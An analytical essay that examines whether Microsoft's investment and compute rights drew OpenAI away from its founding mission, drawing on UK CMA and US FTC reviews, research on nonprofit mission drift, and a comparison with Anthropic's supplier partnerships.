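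Amazon's stake in Anthropic may be a stronger tie than its contract. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reported that Amazon valued the stake at $238.7 billion at the end of September. That is more than twice what Anthropic has committed to spend with Amazon. Amazon therefore has a great deal to lose from anything that would slow Anthropic's growth, including a decision by Anthropic to slow down. In 2019, by contrast, Hood expected Microsoft to profit mainly from OpenAI's cloud bills, whatever happened to the shares.

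Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as showing that Anthropic will slow its most advanced work only if the rest of the industry does too. He adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust meant to protect the mission. If he is right, suppliers' low voting power indicates who would decide to slow down, but not whether Anthropic could afford to. However, Anthropic's stated reasons for racing are about competitors, so a company that owed nothing to any supplier might reason the same way.

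### Why one comparison cannot settle it

Anthropic is a poor test of whether the people who objected to Microsoft's terms did better by leaving, because too many other things changed between 2019 and 2026.

OpenAI had almost no revenue in 2019, when few investors believed that language models would make money. By the time Amazon and Google invested in Anthropic in 2023, ChatGPT had shown how much such models could earn, and Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI had given both companies a reason to want a laboratory of their own. Anthropic could use each company's interest to seek better terms from the other. OpenAI could hardly have done that in 2019 if, as Nadella testified, other investors had turned it down.

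By 2026, more companies were also selling computing power. Anthropic rented capacity from SpaceXAI, Akamai and Nscale as well as the three big clouds. *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* describes Anthropic as having "scrambled" for capacity after demand for its products took it by surprise. Anthropic may therefore have diversified partly because no single supplier could deliver everything it needed in time.

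OpenAI moved from one supplier to several and ended Microsoft's exclusive license while keeping Altman as chief executive and Microsoft as its largest partner. Growing revenue and Amazon's interest can explain that change, but Amodei's principles can't. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that the same commercial factors account for some of Anthropic's better terms.

They may not account for all of them. OpenAI had to negotiate for more than a year to get out of exclusivity, and Microsoft kept 27% of the company, a share of revenue until 2030 and rights to its models until 2032. Anthropic's suppliers had no comparable exclusive rights to give up. Anthropic's founders had seen the Microsoft contract from inside OpenAI, and they gave Amazon and Google shares without votes. A laboratory that refused a supplier's veto in 2019, with no revenue and only one serious offer, would be a fairer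 test of whether conviction made the difference, but no such laboratory is known.

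## What scholars and regulators say about compute dependence and mission drift

Two labs are too few to show whether taking money from a supplier of computing power usually changes what a lab does. Competition regulators in the United States and Britain have examined several such partnerships, using legal powers to demand documents that reporters could not get. Scholars have also studied thousands of ordinary charities that earn commercial income. Their work helps in judging whether Microsoft's money could have drawn OpenAI away from its mission, and how anyone could tell, though none of them set out to explain the quarrel between Amodei and Altman.

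### When a supplier gains influence

According to resource dependence theory in organizational studies, an organization tends to adapt to the wishes of those who control something it needs. Dependence matters here only if it gives the supplier power over the customer's decisions. Every company depends on its electricity supplier, for example, but the supplier has no say in what the company sells.

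The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which reviews mergers, applies roughly that test to AI companies. In *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), it examined how far Microsoft could shape OpenAI's commercial policy. British law distinguishes between material influence, which is the ability to affect a company's policy (by vetoing proposals, for instance), and de facto control, which is the ability to decide it. The CMA began investigating in December 2023, after Microsoft had helped Altman return to OpenAI, to find out whether Microsoft had moved from influence to control. After reading internal documents from both companies, it concluded that Microsoft had a "high degree of material influence" but not control.

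The CMA dated Microsoft's influence over OpenAI to the 2019 investment, and Microsoft agreed. OpenAI at first denied this influence, but in 2024 it gave the CMA examples of how Microsoft used its leverage. Microsoft lost nothing by agreeing, because influence that began in 2019 was too old for the CMA to review. OpenAI's later account also suited it, because by autumn 2024 it was complaining that Microsoft might use the planned restructuring to gain more influence. The CMA's own reading of the documents is therefore better evidence than what either company told it.

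The CMA found that Microsoft could put "significant pressure" on OpenAI by controlling its computing, and that this had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with companies that used other clouds. Most of the evidence is missing from the public version of the findings, but two cases from 2023 are partly readable. In one, OpenAI approached Microsoft about working with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration did not go ahead. In the other, Apple proposed building ChatGPT features into its devices, and Microsoft seems to have been content to let OpenAI make the deal. Both cases concern OpenAI's choice of business partners. The CMA noted that OpenAI itself decided which models to develop and what research to do.

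The CMA wrote in a footnote that under the 2019 agreements Microsoft was "solely responsible for commercialising new AI technologies" from the partnership, and that OpenAI gained some right to do so only in 2021. That is a much stronger role than the "preferred partner" described in the announcements. It is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI selling access to GPT-3 from June 2020. Microsoft may have given permission, or the clause may have covered only some of OpenAI's technology. If OpenAI needed permission, it depended on Microsoft for the right to sell its first product as well as for the machines that ran it.

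The CMA's conclusion about control applies to 2025, not to 2019 or 2020. It relied particularly on recent changes that made OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft, such as the partial end of Microsoft's exclusivity in January 2025. OpenAI had also raised $6.6 billion from investors in October 2024, whereas in 2020 it had no comparable alternative to Microsoft. CMA staff had not thought the original investment worth investigating, because AI was at an early stage and OpenAI sold nothing in the UK, and by 2023 it was too late to investigate it. The CMA therefore decided it had no jurisdiction. It did not decide whether the partnership harmed competition, and it warned against reading its decision as a finding of no concerns.

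### Circular spending and the cost of leaving

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. By its count, they involved more than $20 billion of investment. The FTC ordered all five companies to hand over information in January 2024, and its staff published their findings a year later in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). Staff hid the names in most of the confidential documents, so an email they quote may have come from any of the three cloud companies.

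Staff found that the cloud companies held consultation, control and exclusivity rights "to varying degrees." At least one of them received advance notice of its partner's important decisions. Staff also noted that one person had sat on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI for more than three years. That person was Reid Hoffman, an early funder of OpenAI, who left its board in March 2023. Microsoft never used its right to appoint a director, but Hoffman was on both boards when it licensed GPT-3.

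Like OpenAI, other laboratories spent much of their investors' money on those investors' cloud services, which the staff call "circular spending." One cloud company wrote that its risk was limited because, if its partner could not raise more money, it could use the computing capacity itself or resell it. Laboratories also benefit, since some received discounts much larger than certain advertised ones.

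Leaving a cloud can be expensive even when the contract allows it, because engineers have to move data and adapt software. FTC staff thought OpenAI was still moving to Azure in December 2020, seventeen months after it had agreed to. Their evidence is thin, because it consists of one change to GPT-2's public code, labeled "move to azure," and by then GPT-2 was an old model that OpenAI had little reason to move quickly.

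Switching clouds would probably have been technically easier for OpenAI than for some later laboratories. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on Nvidia chips, which several clouds rented out. When the FTC staff wrote their report, Amazon and Google offered their own AI chips only on their own clouds, so a laboratory that had built its software around those chips would have had to change both chip and cloud.

FTC staff did not say whether any of this was illegal. They also did not assess its effect on competition, which would have required evidence from companies outside the study. Two commissioners still partly dissented (Ferguson, 2025, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*). Neither regulator examined OpenAI's mission. Competition officials ask whether a partnership hurts rivals and customers, and a laboratory could abandon its founding purpose without hurting either.

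### When a change of course is drift

Researchers who study nonprofits usually take mission drift to mean choosing financial stability over social goals. In *More Easy to Serve Inc* (2025), Suykens, Hvenmark and colleagues define it more broadly, as a perceived gap between an organization's identity and its actions. They also ask when a change in mission counts as drift, since organizations have to respond to changing circumstances. For example, a charity that replaces its soup kitchen with cash grants may still be serving its mission if it feeds more people that way.

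American charities must describe their mission on their tax forms every year. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares OpenAI's forms for 2016 to 2024. OpenAI dropped a sentence about openly sharing its "plans and capabilities" in the form for 2018, and stopped describing itself as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" in the form for 2024.

The first deletion appears to predate Microsoft's investment, but the date is uncertain. OpenAI's form for 2024 came out only in November 2025, and with a similar delay OpenAI would have filed the 2018 form after the July 2019 deal. The April 2018 Charter is more reliable evidence of an earlier change, because OpenAI said in it that it expected to publish less.

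In its 2020 form, OpenAI kept the sentence claiming to be free of any need for financial return, although by its own later account it had to show that year that its technology could earn revenue. By Suykens and colleagues' definition, this is a gap between identity and action, because OpenAI changed its conduct but not its description of itself.

Critics have given more weight to the later deletions. Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit accountability, noticed in *Does AI serve society or shareholders* that the word "safely" was missing from the form for 2024, and concluded that OpenAI was putting profit above safety. Willison's comparison weakens this conclusion a little, because OpenAI had added "safely" only in the form for 2022, though it had mentioned "safe AI" from the start. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a study of OpenAI's public writing, also reports a fivefold increase in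 safety language on the company's website in 2023 and 2024. But words on a form or a website are weak evidence either way, because they don't show how OpenAI used its staff and computers.

### Investors who are also indispensable

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for the way public companies lose their social commitments. Suppose a company avoids a dirty but profitable method, and a bidder who plans to adopt it offers shareholders a high price. Each small shareholder knows that one vote won't decide the outcome, feels little responsibility for it, and sells. Directors who foresee this adopt the dirty method themselves, so that no bidder can outdo them.

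OpenAI had no scattered shareholders, so *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* attributes the pressure on it to "superstakeholders," meaning employees and suppliers who hold a share of future profits and whom the company cannot do without. An ordinary shareholder has little power over a private laboratory, but Microsoft could withhold its computers and the employees could quit. OpenAI gave both a stake because it could not afford to pay them enough in cash. Its safeguards protected the board from shareholders but not from Microsoft or the employees.

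The chapter is mostly about November 2023 and presents its reading of those events as speculation. Applied to 2019, the idea explains why a nonprofit board and a cap on returns were poor protection against Microsoft, which had other kinds of leverage. But it puts too much weight on equity. The chapter argues that suppliers paid in cash prefer a stable customer, while suppliers with a stake want risk and growth. Hood expected Microsoft to profit mainly through Azure, so Microsoft would have wanted OpenAI to grow quickly even without a stake. Employees also differ among themselves, and those in Amodei's group asked for the power to stop product launches.

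One possible remedy is to pay staff partly in shares that depend on safety results, but safety is hard to measure, and some dangers may appear only years after employees receive the shares. A laboratory could also sell bonds that it would not have to repay if it met its social goals, but few investors would buy them.

### Charities that earn commercial income

Between March and September 2022, Suykens and colleagues surveyed nonprofit leaders in Belgium, Sweden, Hawaii and Arizona. The leaders rated on a nine-point scale how far they agreed that their organization sometimes put people who were easy to reach ahead of people with more complex demands. Researchers call this "creaming" and treat it as a sign of mission drift because it lets a charity meet its targets while neglecting those who need it most. About one leader in five agreed to some degree that their organization did this.

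The researchers compared 935 organizations, allowing for differences in country, field, age and other factors. Each additional percentage point of income from sales and investments went with a rise of 0.01 points on the creaming scale, so a charity with only such income would score about one point higher than a charity with none. Competition for funds, rated from 3 to 12, had a similar association. Each step went with a rise of 0.13 points, or about 1.2 points across the full range.

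These differences are small, and the full model explained only 11% of the variation. The survey also can't show which factor caused the other, since charities that prefer easy cases may find it easier to sell their services. Fewer than one in five of the organizations contacted completed the survey, and some leaders probably understated how much they favor easy cases.

Other researchers have found no effect, or the opposite one. Bullock (2022), in *Mission drift and the effectiveness of resource dependence theory*, expected commercial income to make drift more likely, but found no evidence of this in 8,359 tax returns from 961 charities. Ma, Jing and Han (2018), in *Predicting Mission Alignment and Preventing Mission Drift*, measured how closely nonprofits' descriptions of their programs matched the wording of their mission statements. The match was closer when more income came from service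 fees or individual donors, and looser when more came from donations by organizations. That last result is perhaps the nearest to OpenAI's case, although Microsoft was an investor and not a donor. (The method would work badly on OpenAI, because a nonprofit can improve its score by rewriting its mission to fit whatever it now does.)

The kind of commercial income may matter more than the amount. *The scale of mission-embeddedness as a nonprofit revenue classification tool* (Levine Daniel and Kim, 2018) used data on 2,000 arts nonprofits from 2004 to 2012 and found that income closely tied to the mission was associated with better program results, and unrelated income with worse ones. For a theater, ticket sales are related income and rent from its parking lot is unrelated. OpenAI could argue that selling access to GPT-3 was related to its mission because it spread the benefits of AI. A critic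 could reply that the mission was to make AGI go well, and that a service for drafting emails was unrelated to that.

Nonprofits may also get better at combining commercial work with social goals. Worth's *How non profits can use business as a force for good* draws on 14 years of applications to a Canadian funder from nonprofits that wanted to earn money. Over time, the applicants tied their commercial work more closely to their social goals, though they had a reason to describe their plans that way to a funder.

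All this research is about where income comes from, while Amodei reportedly complained about the rights that came with the money. An ordinary charity that charges fees has many customers, none of whom both owns its equipment and can veto its mergers. The studies are therefore evidence against a general rule that commercial money corrupts a mission, but they offer little evidence about a single supplier with Microsoft's powers.

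### The argument, premise by premise

The case that Microsoft's deal bent OpenAI's mission runs roughly like this:

1. Leading AI research needs more computing power than donations can buy.
2. Only a few companies can supply that much.
3. Those companies ask for rights in return.
4. The rights pull the laboratory away from its mission.

OpenAI needed more money in 2019 than its donors were giving, although it could have paid for a single training run of GPT-3 without Microsoft. The argument also assumes that OpenAI had to be a leading laboratory. It could have studied smaller models, or models that other laboratories built. Its founders saw leading as part of the mission because they believed that only a leading laboratory could influence how AGI turned out. Someone who rejects that belief could say that any drift began in 2017, when the founders decided they needed billions of dollars a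 year to compete. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) dates the narrowing of OpenAI's research to the 2019 deal, after which OpenAI favored products with measurable results, but this underrates how committed its researchers already were to scaling.

The shortage of suppliers was less severe in 2019 than it later became. The months-long waits for chips described by FTC staff date from late 2023. In 2019 OpenAI could rent machines from several cloud companies, but perhaps only Microsoft would also put up the money to pay for them.

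Microsoft asked for rights, and they grew over time. In November 2023, Nadella said that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had "all of the rights to continue the innovation." But partners' rights varied across the three partnerships the FTC studied, and Amazon and Google accepted non-voting shares in Anthropic. Compute dependence explains why OpenAI had to concede something in 2019, but not why it had to grant Microsoft a veto over mergers in particular.

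The claim that these rights changed OpenAI's mission has the least evidence. *Between Copyright and Computer Science* (2024) says that once a laboratory takes corporate money with conditions attached, its ability to follow scientific ethics "diminishes and perhaps vanishes." But no published document shows that Microsoft used its rights in 2019 or 2020 to redirect research, end a safety project or force a release. OpenAI did start selling a product, but it needed revenue to attract any large investor, whatever rights that investor held. The contract's clearest effect was on openness, since it apparently kept OpenAI from publishing GPT-3 for a year.

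A right can also constrain a company even if its holder never uses it, because managers may drop plans they expect the holder to block. The CMA found that OpenAI consulted Microsoft about a possible partner in 2023, which is consistent with this effect. Nobody has published a similar example from the first two years.

### Other explanations

OpenAI says that revenue serves the mission, and that its words and approach merely "changed to serve the same goal," as Gioino (2026) reported in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*. This defense is partly reasonable, because a laboratory that ran out of money in 2020 would have done little for humanity. But it could justify almost any profitable decision. It would be more convincing if OpenAI gave examples of money it had turned down because the mission required it to.

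A second possibility is that OpenAI needed a cloud company but negotiated badly, or that Altman was not honest with his colleagues about the terms. This fits the reports about Amodei better than a general theory of dependence does, since he objected to a particular term and to what Altman had told him about it. Weak bargaining is hard to separate from dependence, because an organization with one serious offer can't hold out long for better terms. Dishonesty is easier to separate, because dependence on a supplier would not force a chief executive to mislead his research director about a veto, even if it might force the laboratory to accept one.

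Perhaps the mission was too vague to drift from. Hardly anything clearly violates a promise to benefit all of humanity, and OpenAI's legal purpose included open source only "when applicable." Readers can cite the mission statement to defend the GPT-3 license as a way to fund the mission or to criticize it as a betrayal. But in March 2019 OpenAI also made more specific statements, about not developing commercial products and about merging at its investors' expense, which anyone can compare with its conduct.

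These explanations could all be partly true, but they predict different evidence:

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft's rights bent the mission | Messages from 2019 or 2020 in which managers dropped a plan because Microsoft could block it | The same changes at a laboratory with similar costs and no supplier among its investors |
| Revenue served the mission | Sales or licenses that OpenAI refused on mission grounds | Safety work that managers cut to meet a sales target |
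| OpenAI bargained badly or Altman lacked candor | A draft showing that Microsoft would have accepted an exception for mergers, or that nobody asked for one | A firm refusal from Microsoft that Altman reported accurately |
| The mission was too vague | Independent readers who disagree about whether the deals broke OpenAI's earlier promises | Broad agreement among those readers |

OpenAI's internal records of computing use from 2018 to 2021 would also help, because they would show whether the share for safety work fell after July 2019. Planning documents might show why. OpenAI told the CMA that it alone decides how to divide its resources among research and training, safety work and commercial products. If managers cut the safety share to meet a commitment to Microsoft, that would strongly support the argument from dependence. If the share began to fall before the deal, or only after Amodei's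 group had left, that would point to causes inside OpenAI.
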